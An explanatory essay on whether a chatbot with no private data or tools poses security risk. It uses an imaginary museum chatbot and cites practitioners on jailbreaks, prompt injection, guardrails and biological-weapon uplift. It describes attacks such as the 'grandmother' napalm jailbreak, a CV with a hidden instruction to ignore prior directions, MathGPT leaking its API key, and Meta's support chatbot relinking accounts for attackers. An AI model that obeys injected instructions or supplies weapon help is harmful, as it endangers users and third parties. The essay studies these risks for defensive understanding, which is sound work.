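# Does a chatbot without private data pose a security risk? The argument that the model is the least risky component, and its limits

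## What a chatbot without private data is, and what counts as a security risk

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in ordinary language. Most of those launched since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text, typically from the open internet. The simplest kind answers from what the model learned in training and what the user types. It holds no customer records and cannot send an email or change a booking. Some security practitioners consider such a chatbot close to harmless and think the danger lies in whatever a company later connects to it. Others object that a harmful answer does damage even when every fact in it is public. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of their disagreement comes from using the words "security" and "risk" in different senses.

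### One question to a museum's chatbot

An imaginary art museum wants a help chatbot on its website. It pays a technology company for access to a model instead of training its own, and a staff member writes a page of instructions that contains no secrets. The chatbot must be polite, answer questions about the museum and about art, decline other subjects, and tell people that the museum is open Tuesday to Sunday, ten to five.

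A visitor types, "The label says tempera on panel. What is tempera?" The museum's web software combines the staff's instructions and the visitor's question into a single text and sends it to the technology company's computers. There the model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The web page then displays the answer: tempera is paint made from pigment and a binder, usually egg yolk, and the panel is wood. If the visitor asks a follow-up question, the software sends the instructions, the first question, the first answer and the new question together, because the model keeps no record between calls.

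The *model* is the trained network that turns input text into output text. The *context* is everything the model is given to work from when it answers. Here that means the instructions and the conversation, but in more complex products it also includes anything the software has fetched or the user has attached. The *system* is the model and everything around it, including the web page, any stored data, filters and logs. The technology company is the *provider*, which trains the model and offers it to others, and the museum is the *operator*, which makes the chatbot available to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

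A *tool* is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside the conversation, for example to look up a ticket order or issue a refund. The museum's chatbot has no tools and no private data. It also has no storage shared between visitors, so one visitor's words do not enter another's context. From here on, *plain chatbot* means a chatbot with these limits.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

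Unlike most software, a language model receives the staff's instructions and the visitor's question as one run of text. In an ordinary database, a developer can fix in advance which part of a request is a command and which part is data, so the database never executes what a stranger typed into a form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody can do the same for a language model. The model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in separation between commands and data. Developers can train it to favour the operator's instructions, or mark the visitor's text as data, and both measures help, but neither creates an enforced boundary between the two.

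People who want to make a model misbehave therefore do it with words. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get a model to produce something that its provider trained it to refuse or its operator instructed it to refuse. Providers do a lot of additional training to make models decline requests for things like bomb instructions, and jailbreakers look for wording that gets past it. In a conversation that the analyst firm RedMonk published in December 2023, the software developer Simon Willison described his favourite jailbreak. A user told ChatGPT that their dead grandmother used to whisper napalm-factory secrets at bedtime, asked it to play her part, and got the recipe. The jailbreak had stopped working by the time Willison told the story.

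*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that makes a model depart from the instructions of its operator or user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter has typed nothing unusual, and the applicant has never used the system himself. Security people often call this *indirect* prompt injection.

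People use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. For example, they may disagree about whether it is prompt injection when a visitor tells the museum's chatbot to forget about art and write a poem about a pirate.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts on the subject, Willison (2025) defines it as an attack on software that combines a developer's prompt with untrusted text, in which the untrusted text overrides the developer's instructions. His usual example is a translation app whose user tells it to talk like a pirate instead of translating into French. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety training in the model itself.

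Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models, used to think of jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. He came to the same view as Willison after a public exchange involving Willison and other researchers. He then wrote Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), which contains an example much like the museum's. A website recommends books, and its developer's prompt asks for a book to suit the following person. Instead of describing himself, a visitor tells the model to ignore that request and threaten the president. Schulhoff calls this prompt injection because a user has overridden a developer's instructions. He calls it jailbreaking when someone coaxes bomb instructions out of a model to which no developer has added instructions. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says that both can lead to the same harm, such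 as hate speech, and that the name depends only on what the attacker was attacking. He also concedes that definitions differ between the big laboratories and among researchers inside them.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection differently. The attacker has to be a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who gets malicious instructions into the conversation. The pirate poem is not an injection under this definition, because only the visitor was involved. OpenAI also traces the term itself to the idea of such a third party, which fits poorly with the translation app, where the person typing overrides the app's instructions.

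Who wrote the text matters more than which label it gets. The visitor who talks the museum's chatbot into writing a pirate poem has changed a conversation that only he can see. *Jailbreak* is the less confusing word for what he did, since the staff had told the model to decline other subjects. A third party has almost no way to inject text, because this chatbot fetches nothing by itself. He would have to get a visitor to paste his text into the chat. Willison said in the RedMonk conversation that injecting a chatbot of this kind does not matter much, because the only person it can harm is the user who supplied the input. He meant this as reassurance, and it is reassuring for an operator, though the user may see it differently.

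### Security and moderation

Security engineers traditionally sort what they protect into three categories. *Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to information can read it. *Integrity* means that nobody can alter data or programs without permission. *Availability* means that the service works when its legitimate users need it.

All three apply to the museum, though only to a modest degree. A visitor might get the chatbot to recite the staff's instructions, which would technically breach confidentiality, though the instructions contain only opening hours and house rules. Breaking into the website and changing those hours would be an attack on integrity. An attacker could also target availability by flooding the chatbot with messages until it stopped responding or the museum could no longer pay the provider's bill.

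If the chatbot insults a visitor or gives one a recipe for napalm, nobody has read a secret, the museum's records are unchanged, and the service is still running. Integrity could cover the case if it included any output the museum didn't intend, but then a wrong date for a painting would also be a breach, and few security teams would want to log it as one.

Practitioners have dealt with this misfit in two ways. Schulhoff asks whether someone attacked the system. He therefore treats tricking a chatbot into hate speech, or into giving information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as an AI security problem. He sees the field as now mostly about *adversarial robustness*, a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks. He puts invented facts and biased answers under safety or capability, because no attacker caused them.

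Willison judges security risk by what an attack gains access to. In the RedMonk conversation, he expanded on a distinction drawn by the host, Kate Holterhoff, between moderation and security. Moderation aims to stop a model from saying bad things, while security aims to stop an attacker from making it leak private data or take actions through its tools. Willison complained that people constantly confuse the two, and that some dismiss prompt injection because they see any defence against it as censorship. He replied that a lecturer might reasonably want a model to write a racist poem, to show a class how bad such poems are, but would still not want it to give his private data to anyone who asks.

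Willison also thinks that moderation can tolerate a higher failure rate than security. If moderation fails once in a hundred attempts, someone sees objectionable text, which may embarrass the provider. If a defence around private data fails as often, attackers will keep trying until they find an attack that works, share it, and steal the data. A defence that works 99 per cent of the time may therefore be good enough for moderation, but he calls it a failing grade in security.

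The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how serious a problem is. It makes the napalm recipe a moderation problem rather than a security problem in Willison's sense, and the recipe could still be a serious problem. Willison thinks anyone determined to make napalm could probably find the recipe without a language model, but that is a separate factual claim that doesn't follow from the definition. For the museum's chatbot, which has no data to leak and no tools to misuse, nearly everything that could go wrong in a conversation counts as a moderation problem. Someone who says the chatbot poses no security risk may therefore be saying little more than how they define a security risk.

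### Risk to whom?

Schulhoff tells companies that they don't need to care about adversarial robustness if their chatbot has no database or tools behind it. When he asks whether harmful output would be bad for the world, he answers "Potentially". He adds that a user could get the same output directly from the underlying model, so only the laboratory that built the model can prevent it. His claim is therefore about the risk to the company, and it leaves open whether the chatbot poses a risk to others.

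The parties that matter are the operator, the user, and third parties, meaning everyone else whom the conversation might affect.

The museum's most likely problem is what Willison calls a screenshot attack, in which somebody tricks the chatbot into saying something embarrassing and publishes a screenshot. This does real but limited harm to the museum's reputation, and it doesn't bring an intruder any closer to its payroll or ticket database.

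Visitors are in a different position because they bring private data with them. Someone who asks about step-free access may mention a diagnosis. In March 2023, many people feared that a model would absorb their questions and repeat them to strangers. David C and Paul J explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* that the models of the time did not learn from queries automatically, but that the provider could see the queries, stored them, and would almost certainly use them to develop the service at some point. Stored queries can also leak, be hacked, or pass to a new owner with a different approach to privacy. Sometimes a query is sensitive because of who asked it, and their example is a chief executive asking how best to lay off an employee. So even if the operator gives a chatbot no private data, a good deal of it may still end up in stored logs.

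The visitor may also act on what the chatbot tells him. When the host of a May 2023 webinar asked Willison about simple chatbots, he began with harm to users, which can occur even if the chatbot has no access to a database. He cited a Belgian man who, according to his widow, died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

A chatbot can harm third parties who never see the conversation. David C and Paul J expected criminals to use language models to write convincing phishing emails in languages the criminals did not speak well. The person who opens such an email has no dealings with the provider or the operator. Willison's theoretical worst case is similar, with a model helping someone commit a crime they could not have managed without it. In March 2024, Willison had not heard of a real instance.

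The same event can affect each of them differently. Suppose a visitor uses the grandmother story on the museum's chatbot, gets a working recipe and sets fire to a neighbour's garage. The museum gets bad press but loses no data. The visitor faces a criminal charge and may have burns. The neighbour has lost a garage and could have been hurt or killed. "No meaningful risk" fairly describes the museum's security position, but not the neighbour's.

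The neighbour is harmed by the fire even if the museum could have done little to prevent it. Schulhoff's advice addresses who can prevent a harm, not who suffers it. The museum's defence would be helped by evidence that the chatbot made no difference because the visitor would have found the recipe in a library or through a search engine anyway. The risk that a system adds to what people can already do by existing means is called *marginal risk*. It has to be measured, and it may differ between napalm, a phishing email and a biological weapon.

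## The case that the model is the least risky component

An attacker who could make the museum's chatbot say anything would still learn only the museum's opening hours and house rules. Latio's *LLM Security Architecture*, an article in a newsletter for people who choose and run security software, builds a general argument on cases like this. It calls the model "the least risky piece of any LLM architecture" and argues that the danger comes from what developers add to a user's question and what their software does with the answer.

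James Berthoty very probably wrote the article. He is a former cloud and application security engineer who runs Latio, according to *James Berthoty*, a short biography from the security training organisation SANS. When the article appeared, most applications built on language models did little more than pass a question to a model and display the reply. Berthoty's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) described that as an early phase, so the article is presumably older than the report.

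Latio's argument is partly a complaint about the market for language-model security. Investors had already put millions into start-ups in this market, and Latio thought much of what they sold was fear. One popular product was a browser plug-in that watches what employees type into ChatGPT and similar services. Latio accepts that the provider may store what they type, but replies that most providers let customers opt out and that a sensitive detail from one prompt is extremely unlikely to resurface in a later model's answers. In Latio's view, a company that doesn't already worry about employees sharing documents publicly has no reason to start worrying with chatbots.

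Latio makes a sharper distinction for applications that companies build themselves. It says that an application that only passes questions to a model has "zero security concern", while one that also looks up company data to help the model answer has "massive security concerns". A few paragraphs later, Latio changes "zero" to "very little risk", which is easier to defend.

### The argument and its conditions

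Latio doesn't set out its reasoning formally, but it comes to this:

1. A model trained on public data has nothing non-public to return, so long as nobody adds private material to its context.
2. Each user sees only their own session, so someone who manipulates the chatbot changes only the answers that they themselves receive.
3. Risk therefore enters when developers add data to the user's question, or when their software does something with the answer beyond displaying it.
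4. Where developers do neither, an attacker has very little to gain.

Latio applies this argument to what it considers the worst case, in which a user types in their social security number and tells the model to store it and do everything it can to share it with an attacker. Latio expects the model to reply that the question is weird and that it can't help. Even if the model answered "Done, I've sent it", the number wouldn't have reached the attacker, because a plain chatbot has no function for sending anything. But the number would be in the provider's logs, and perhaps in the operator's.

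The conclusion depends on several conditions. The most obvious is that the operator puts no private data in the chatbot's instructions or databases. Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA whose team had helped test and secure dozens of systems built on language models, told developers in *Practical LLM Security* (2024) not to expect their prompts to stay secret. If the museum's staff wrote the title of an unannounced exhibition into the instructions, the chatbot could leak it even if they had told it never to mention the title.

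A guardrail, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, could leak the same secret. In Harang's example, a company blocks any discussion of a confidential project. A user asks about "project c" and then "project cass", and each time the chatbot finds no reference to such a project. When he tries "project cassiterite", the chatbot says it can't discuss that, so he knows he has guessed the name.

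The argument also fails, for a different reason, if the chatbot has a shared cache. A cache stores earlier answers so that the software can reuse them for similar questions, which is faster than asking the model again. The museum might well want one, since many visitors will ask what tempera is. But something that one visitor got the model to write can then turn up in another visitor's conversation. Latio gives the example of a user who has the application create and save a malicious script, and says that an operator with a cache needs to check both inputs and outputs, just as it would with private data.

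The software also must not run the model's output as commands. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff described a website, MathGPT, that did. When a user typed in a maths problem, the site asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to write code to solve it, then ran that code on the same server as everything else. Someone asked for code that would reveal the application's secrets, obtained its OpenAI API key, which lets software use OpenAI's models at the key holder's expense, and reported the problem to the site's owner. For a system like this, Schulhoff recommends running the code in an isolated container, where it can't reach anything valuable. An attacker could still trick the model just as easily, but would gain little by doing so.

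The last condition is routine. Browsers run scripts they find in a web page, so if an answer contains a script and the page inserts the answer unaltered, the browser may run the script. Web developers prevent this by *escaping* the text, which means replacing the characters that mark the start of code with harmless equivalents. They already do this for comment boxes and search fields, and Latio thinks a plain chatbot needs no special checks beyond escaping.

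Nobody can tell from the chat window whether a system meets these conditions. MathGPT answered typed questions, as the museum's chatbot does, and its users had no particular reason to suspect that it ran code. So an operator who knows exactly what its software does can take reassurance from the Latio argument, but the argument is a poor basis for assuming that a system is safe because it looks like a simple chatbot.

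The premise about training data is also weaker than Latio suggests. A model trained on public text can still reveal private details or secrets if the text contained them and the model memorised them. Harang lists attacks that recover samples of the training data among the real threats to confidentiality.

By June 2025, Berthoty had changed his emphasis but not his basic view. He said basic chat interfaces offered "minimal security risk" because the AI could access only the prompt, and added that standard chatbots are relatively low-risk if they have "secure settings enabled". His main concern is how quickly a system can stop being low-risk. Letting an AI agent look up internal data or act for users can turn a low-risk scenario into a high-stakes one, he says, and a simple authentication mistake can then expose one user's data to another. The worst case is the "lethal trifecta" described in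 *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), where a system combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

### Where attackers have actually got in

Harang's evidence from deployed systems fits Latio's account quite well. His colleagues had found tools that ran whatever code or database query the model produced, confidential documents that the wrong employees could search because nobody had set the permissions properly, and session logs in insecure storage. His slide on jailbreaking was headed "Still not a security issue", with the qualification that it might be one on a very generous reading.

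That is useful support from someone with no obvious stake in Latio's argument, but it is weaker than it might seem. Harang excluded ethics and trustworthiness from "security" at the outset, so his verdict on jailbreaking follows largely from his definition. He also chose to focus on problems that his team saw in deployed systems, and he noted that applications that look up documents were over-represented among them. He mentioned attacks on the model itself, such as planting bad training data, but said that others had covered them well. He mostly wasn't looking at plain chatbots, so his list of the ways connected systems fail can't show how often plain chatbots do.

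Later incidents also point to the software around the model. Willison (2026) summarised research by a firm called Parameter Labs, which found a way to take over ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT can write small interactive web pages and display them to the user inside a sandboxed frame, a sealed-off part of the page whose code shouldn't be able to reach the user's account. The researchers escaped the frame through MathLive, a software library that OpenAI used in displaying graphs. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard, which could be triggered in the surrounding page, outside the frame. The attack took a chain of steps that Willison called quite complex, and it began with a component for typing mathematics that few people would think of as part of an AI system.

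Sometimes the weakness is in the user's own browser. Security Boulevard reported that a Chrome extension with 6 million users, along with seven other Chrome and Edge extensions, had spent months silently collecting people's conversations with AI chatbots. Users had installed the extensions themselves, so no attacker had to jailbreak anything. An extension like that could copy what a visitor told the museum's chatbot about a diagnosis, even if the museum had followed all of Latio's advice.

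Two breaches in 2025 were also failures in ordinary software around a chatbot. One involved the hiring chatbot used by McDonald's. The other involved Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft. Attackers stole access tokens from Drift, which are credentials that one program uses to log in to another.

A case at Meta shows the risk of giving a chatbot too much authority. Attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to link the accounts to new email addresses that they supplied. Willison (2026) found this hard to believe until he saw that several sources had verified it. Meta had connected the chatbot to its account recovery process, and the chatbot could take someone through every step. He thought the attack barely qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers had simply asked. The model did make the wrong decision, but it could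 only do damage because Meta had let it make that decision.

We can't conclude from these cases that the model itself is harmless, because people compile lists of breaches by looking for exposed data and hijacked accounts. On Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff mentioned that the man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT in planning it. Schulhoff didn't know whether the man had needed a jailbreak or had simply asked. Either way, no customer records leaked and nobody broke into OpenAI's servers, so the case would not appear in a list of data breaches. The case is also not enough to determine whether the man could have managed without ChatGPT. That would require comparing what people can do with a chatbot and without one.

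### Schulhoff's advice to operators

Latio's argument hardly addresses misuse of the answers. Schulhoff does address it, and he still reaches a similar conclusion for operators. On Lenny's Podcast, he discussed chatbots that answer common questions or help people find things on a website. He said that users can get the same output elsewhere and that the only harm the company can suffer is to its reputation.

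Schulhoff thinks even that harm is limited, because a screenshot proves little. Anyone can use their browser's developer tools to edit the text on the page and make the museum's chatbot appear to have praised Hitler. This argument works for private conversations, but it is weaker when the chatbot speaks in public, as in one of his own examples. A company that promoted remote work ran a chatbot on Twitter, and people got it to post threats against the president. These were real posts on the company's account, and the company eventually shut the chatbot down.

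Schulhoff adds a condition similar to Latio's, that a company should make sure its chatbot is just a chatbot. He says a user can make a system leak any data it has access to and take any actions available to it, in any order. Latio considers chatbots that look up documents a massive concern, but Schulhoff sees no robustness problem with them as long as the operator has set the permissions properly. Both think permissions matter, but Latio has less faith that an operator will get them right.

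Schulhoff tells operators not to bother with guardrails, for two reasons. First, even if the museum's website had a perfect filter, a visitor could ask ChatGPT instead. Second, he believes the filters fail. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested guardrails and other defences against attackers who could learn from each attempt. By his account on Lenny's Podcast, human attackers broke every defence within perhaps 10 to 30 attempts. Automated attackers needed a couple of orders of magnitude more attempts and succeeded in about 90 per cent of cases.

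He supports this by pointing to the number of possible prompts, which he says is a one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5. He argues that a guardrail that stops 99 per cent of them still lets through a practically infinite number. I don't think this should persuade anyone by itself. Vendors could object that almost all of those prompts are gibberish that no attacker would send. Operators need to know how many attempts a real attacker requires, and the test with human attackers is much better evidence of that than the arithmetic.

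Even so, a guardrail that a determined person can beat in 30 attempts may help against people who aren't determined. Harang thinks guardrails are best suited to moderating content and managing conversations with well-meaning users, and are generally less effective as security tools. The museum might reasonably want one for school groups. Schulhoff himself allows that a very specific guardrail, such as one that stops a company's chatbot from discussing competitors, may have some value. His advice is strongest against the claim that a guardrail on a plain chatbot keeps dangerous information from someone determined to get it.

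### Why the provider can't make the same argument

The claim that a user could get the same text elsewhere can be called the *substitution argument*. It is sound for an operator like the museum as long as the alternative is about as easy to use and no better guarded. If ChatGPT is just as likely to provide a napalm recipe, someone who wants one gains nothing by asking an art museum's chatbot. An operator would lose this defence if its model had much weaker safeguards than the public assistants, because its chatbot would provide text that they refused to.

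The substitution argument also applies only to people who are looking for a particular text. It doesn't cover a visitor who asked the museum's chatbot about step-free access, got a wrong answer and arrived to find a staircase. He believed the answer because it came from the museum.

The argument has a different problem when a provider uses it. The museum can say that the same content is available from ChatGPT, but OpenAI can't use that to excuse ChatGPT. It could point to Claude or Gemini instead, but Anthropic and Google could then point back to ChatGPT, and each company could supply the napalm recipe on the grounds that the other two already did. Each would be right that refusing alone would achieve nothing, and the recipe would be available from all three. If they all refused, the user would have to look elsewhere.

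A provider can avoid this circular argument by pointing to an outside source, such as a library, a search engine, or an open model that people can download and run themselves. Schulhoff mentions open models for this reason, since users can get them to do whatever they want. This is a better argument, but it is now a claim about marginal risk, and the provider needs evidence for it. The claim may well be true of napalm. It's harder to make for a provider's newest model, because customers pay for that model when it does something the free alternatives can't.

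Schulhoff doesn't extend his advice to providers. He also makes an exception, in passing, for the worst kind of answer. On Lenny's Podcast, he said that chatbots can do only very limited damage, "assuming they don't invent a new bioweapon or something like that".

The exception makes sense because nobody can look up a weapon that doesn't exist yet, but it may be too narrow. Suppose a model invents nothing but works out why a particular person's experiment keeps failing. Every fact it uses might be in a textbook, but he couldn't look up which of them explains his results. Whether models do this well enough to matter is a question about uplift, the measured gain in someone's success when they have a chatbot. If they do, the fact that the information is public doesn't mean the user could have got the same help elsewhere, as the substitution argument requires.

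The museum still has little reason to ignore Schulhoff's advice. If its chatbot could help somebody make a new pathogen, so could the same model on the provider's own website, and a filter at the museum would only send that person there. A filter at the provider is more useful because an attacker can't get round it by switching to another website that runs the same model. In December 2025, Schulhoff said that it had become much harder to get information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Claude, and he credited Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which filter what goes into and comes out of the model. He added that people could still do it in under an hour, which isn't long. But his assessment doesn't fit well with his blanket statement that guardrails don't work, since they can make an attacker's job harder.

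### Is safety a property of the model?

Schulhoff leaves the problem of harmful answers to the labs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, doubt that the labs can do much about it by changing the model. They argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. The model usually lacks this information, and someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to provide it.

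The argument's main example is phishing. An email tells an employee that a project deadline is urgent and asks her to open an attachment. Her manager and a thief might send identical text, because the malicious part is in the attachment or on a linked web page, and the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model either one. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop people from using it for marketing.

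They find the same difficulty with disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise accurate news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. With biological weapons, they argue, information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting yourself, and spreading it. A model could help with some of this, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping.

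Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse mostly have to be outside the model, where an attacker uses its output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of known malicious websites, which work equally well on emails written by people. They also think a provider can do more by monitoring how people use its model than by training the model to refuse. A single request may look innocent, but hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps along with evidence of a real attack, make misuse easier to recognise, and the provider can then suspend the account.

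Schulhoff's advice overlooks a small difference in monitoring. When someone uses their own ChatGPT account, the provider can review everything they have asked. If they ask through the museum's chatbot, the provider receives the question under the museum's account, mixed in with everyone else's questions about tempera, unless the museum passes on something that identifies the person. Their chance of being caught may therefore differ even if they get the same text.

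Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion sounds a lot like Latio's, but they are asking who can recognise misuse, while Latio is asking where an attacker could get at a company's data. They say that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, and that developers are morally obliged to bear some of it. They never suggest that misuse is unimportant, so an operator who quoted their title as proof that its chatbot was harmless would be misreading them.

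The claim in the paper's title also has exceptions, some of which the paper lists. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The paper puts reproducing memorised copyrighted material in the same category. It also states that training models to refuse is not useless.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* responds to *AI safety is not a model property*, which he says makes a number of important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and he finds blanket statements that rule out either one unhelpful.

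The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with where safety can be judged, while O'Keefe is mainly concerned with where it makes sense to act. A developer can have good reason to act in the model even when the model can't judge the individual case. Narayanan and Kapoor give the best example in a footnote. They had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented. They withdrew the exception but still thought it worthwhile for developers to have their models refuse all nudes. Such a refusal inconveniences legitimate users, but far less than refusing all emails would.

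That footnote suggests a more useful rule than either title. Take one type of request, and let *p* be the share of such requests that come from people who intend harm. Let *H* be the harm that one of them does with the answer, *s* the fraction of that harm that a refusal would actually prevent, and *B* the value of the answer to an ordinary user. Neither essay puts it this way, but refusing is worthwhile when

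*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for an urgent work email comes from a phisher, who does $1,000 of damage with it, and that the email is worth $1 to any other user. Even if refusing these requests stopped the phisher completely, it would prevent an average of 10 cents of damage per request and cost ordinary users about a dollar. On these invented figures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, even if criminals couldn't get the email elsewhere.

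Now suppose that one request in 10,000 for help with a certain kind of pathogen research comes from someone who would cause $1 billion of damage, and that the answer is worth $100 to a legitimate researcher. If refusing prevented a tenth of the damage, it would save an average of $10,000 per request and cost about $100. Refusing both people is clearly the better policy, even though the model still can't tell them apart. O'Keefe's "sometimes" has to cover cases like this.

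The result depends heavily on *s*, the share of the damage that a refusal prevents, and the substitution argument is about how large *s* is. If a refusal prevented only a thousandth of the damage, because almost everyone who wanted to do harm would succeed anyway, the costs and benefits in the pathogen example would be about equal. For the museum, *s* is close to zero whatever the subject, since the same model is available elsewhere. For the provider, *s* depends on how much less damage people could do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model, which can't be determined from a diagram of the system's components.

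## The case that harmful answers are a risk even when the information is public

The people who worry most about harmful answers usually accept that most of the facts are public. They argue that someone who wants to do serious harm has always had to find the right facts, understand them and apply them to their own situation, and that a chatbot now does much of this work for anyone who asks.

In the summer of 2025, an AI company paid David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. According to his account in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, the chatbot went beyond microbiology and produced a plan for an attack, including a security weakness in a large transit system and ways to avoid getting caught. Relman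 was chilled that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement stops him from naming the company, so outsiders can't check how good the plan was.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent years collecting conversations like this. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and by his account the instructions were accurate. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wants the industry to withhold a wider range of biological information from everyone except approved users. Because he already knew which instructions were right, his demonstration is less informative about what ChatGPT could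 do for someone who didn't.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a different argument in testimony to a US Senate committee, reported by The Washington Times (2023). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep people safe. He said AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in the rest within two to three years.

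Relman and Esvelt could be right even if every relevant fact is on the web, but Amodei's argument depends on a model supplying things that a searcher couldn't find, such as the *tacit knowledge* that scientists pick up by repeating an experiment and rarely write down. If he is right, some of the answers that matter most contain information that isn't public.

### What a chatbot does that a search engine doesn't

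Suppose a man who admired the museum's panels mixes his own tempera at home, and after a week the paint cracks. He searches for the cause and finds accurate pages about too much egg yolk, thick layers, a badly prepared surface and damp, but he can't tell which applies to him. He then describes the problem to a chatbot, which asks what he painted on. He says canvas, which he hadn't thought worth mentioning. The chatbot explains that egg tempera dries brittle and needs a rigid support, works out a recipe for the pigment he has left, and tells him to prime the new panel first.

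A search engine can do some of what the chatbot did for him. The chatbot *selected* the relevant facts. A search engine also does this when it ranks pages, but the searcher has to know roughly what to search for. The chatbot *combined* facts from different places, which a traditional search engine leaves to the reader, though a good handbook does it for common problems. It also *corrected* his mistake, *adapted* the recipe to his materials and *brought up* priming, which he hadn't asked about. A handbook may cover priming, but it can't take into account that he used canvas. For that he would have needed someone who knew about tempera and had time to answer his questions.

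So the closest existing substitute for a chatbot is a patient expert, and a search engine is a rather poor one. A painter can find experts on many forums, but someone planning a mass poisoning can't describe his difficulties there without some risk that a reader will call the police.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at the pandemic-preparedness non-profit SecureBio, gives most weight to a chatbot's ability to combine scattered information. He told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything synthesised, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". That difference is becoming less clear, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

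SecureBio has also tried to measure correction with its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. This is good evidence that models know more than people can easily look up. But someone had already noticed the important details of each experiment and put them in the question, whereas the man with the cracked paint left out the canvas and got the right answer only because the chatbot asked about it.

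Models can also fail to correct mistakes that a good teacher would correct. When biologists testing Anthropic's models proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model often encouraged them and elaborated on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed people from cold war weapons programmes, points out that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. An attacker who followed bad advice would lose money and time, and might attract attention. In a laboratory trial published in February 2026, novices with a chatbot did no better than those with only the internet.

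The points a user hasn't thought to ask about may matter most for the parts of an attack that aren't biology. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. According to Transformer, the attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands if it had gone as the cult originally planned. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the cult hadn't figured out how and where to release the sarin. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the New York Times transcripts, thinks experienced attackers have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Götting says this operational side is less well understood, and most tests of AI models focus on laboratory work.

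None of this gives anyone a reason to attack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, but biological attacks are extremely rare. Most people with the skill don't want to use it, and it is rare among those who want to kill large numbers of people. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei worried that malicious but otherwise average people could use a model's intelligence. If he is right, a chatbot can be dangerous just by helping the few people who are already malicious.

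### Earlier versions of the argument

People were arguing about the danger of combining public facts long before chatbots. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. A few young physicists, chiefly David Dobson and Robert Selden, worked on the design using only the open literature. They had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They rejected the easier of the two basic types of bomb because it wasn't challenging enough. By 1967 they had produced a design for the harder type that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

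The experiment strongly supports the claim that public facts can add up to something that governments regard as secret. It also suggests that the skill to use the facts was scarcer than the facts themselves, and people now fear that a chatbot will supply that skill. But Dobson and Selden were physicists with years to spend, so their success is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do. They also had help from the laboratory's staff. When they described an experiment they would run to test part of the design, the staff told them what the result would have been. Finally, they produced only a design on paper. To build the bomb, a country would still have needed plutonium.

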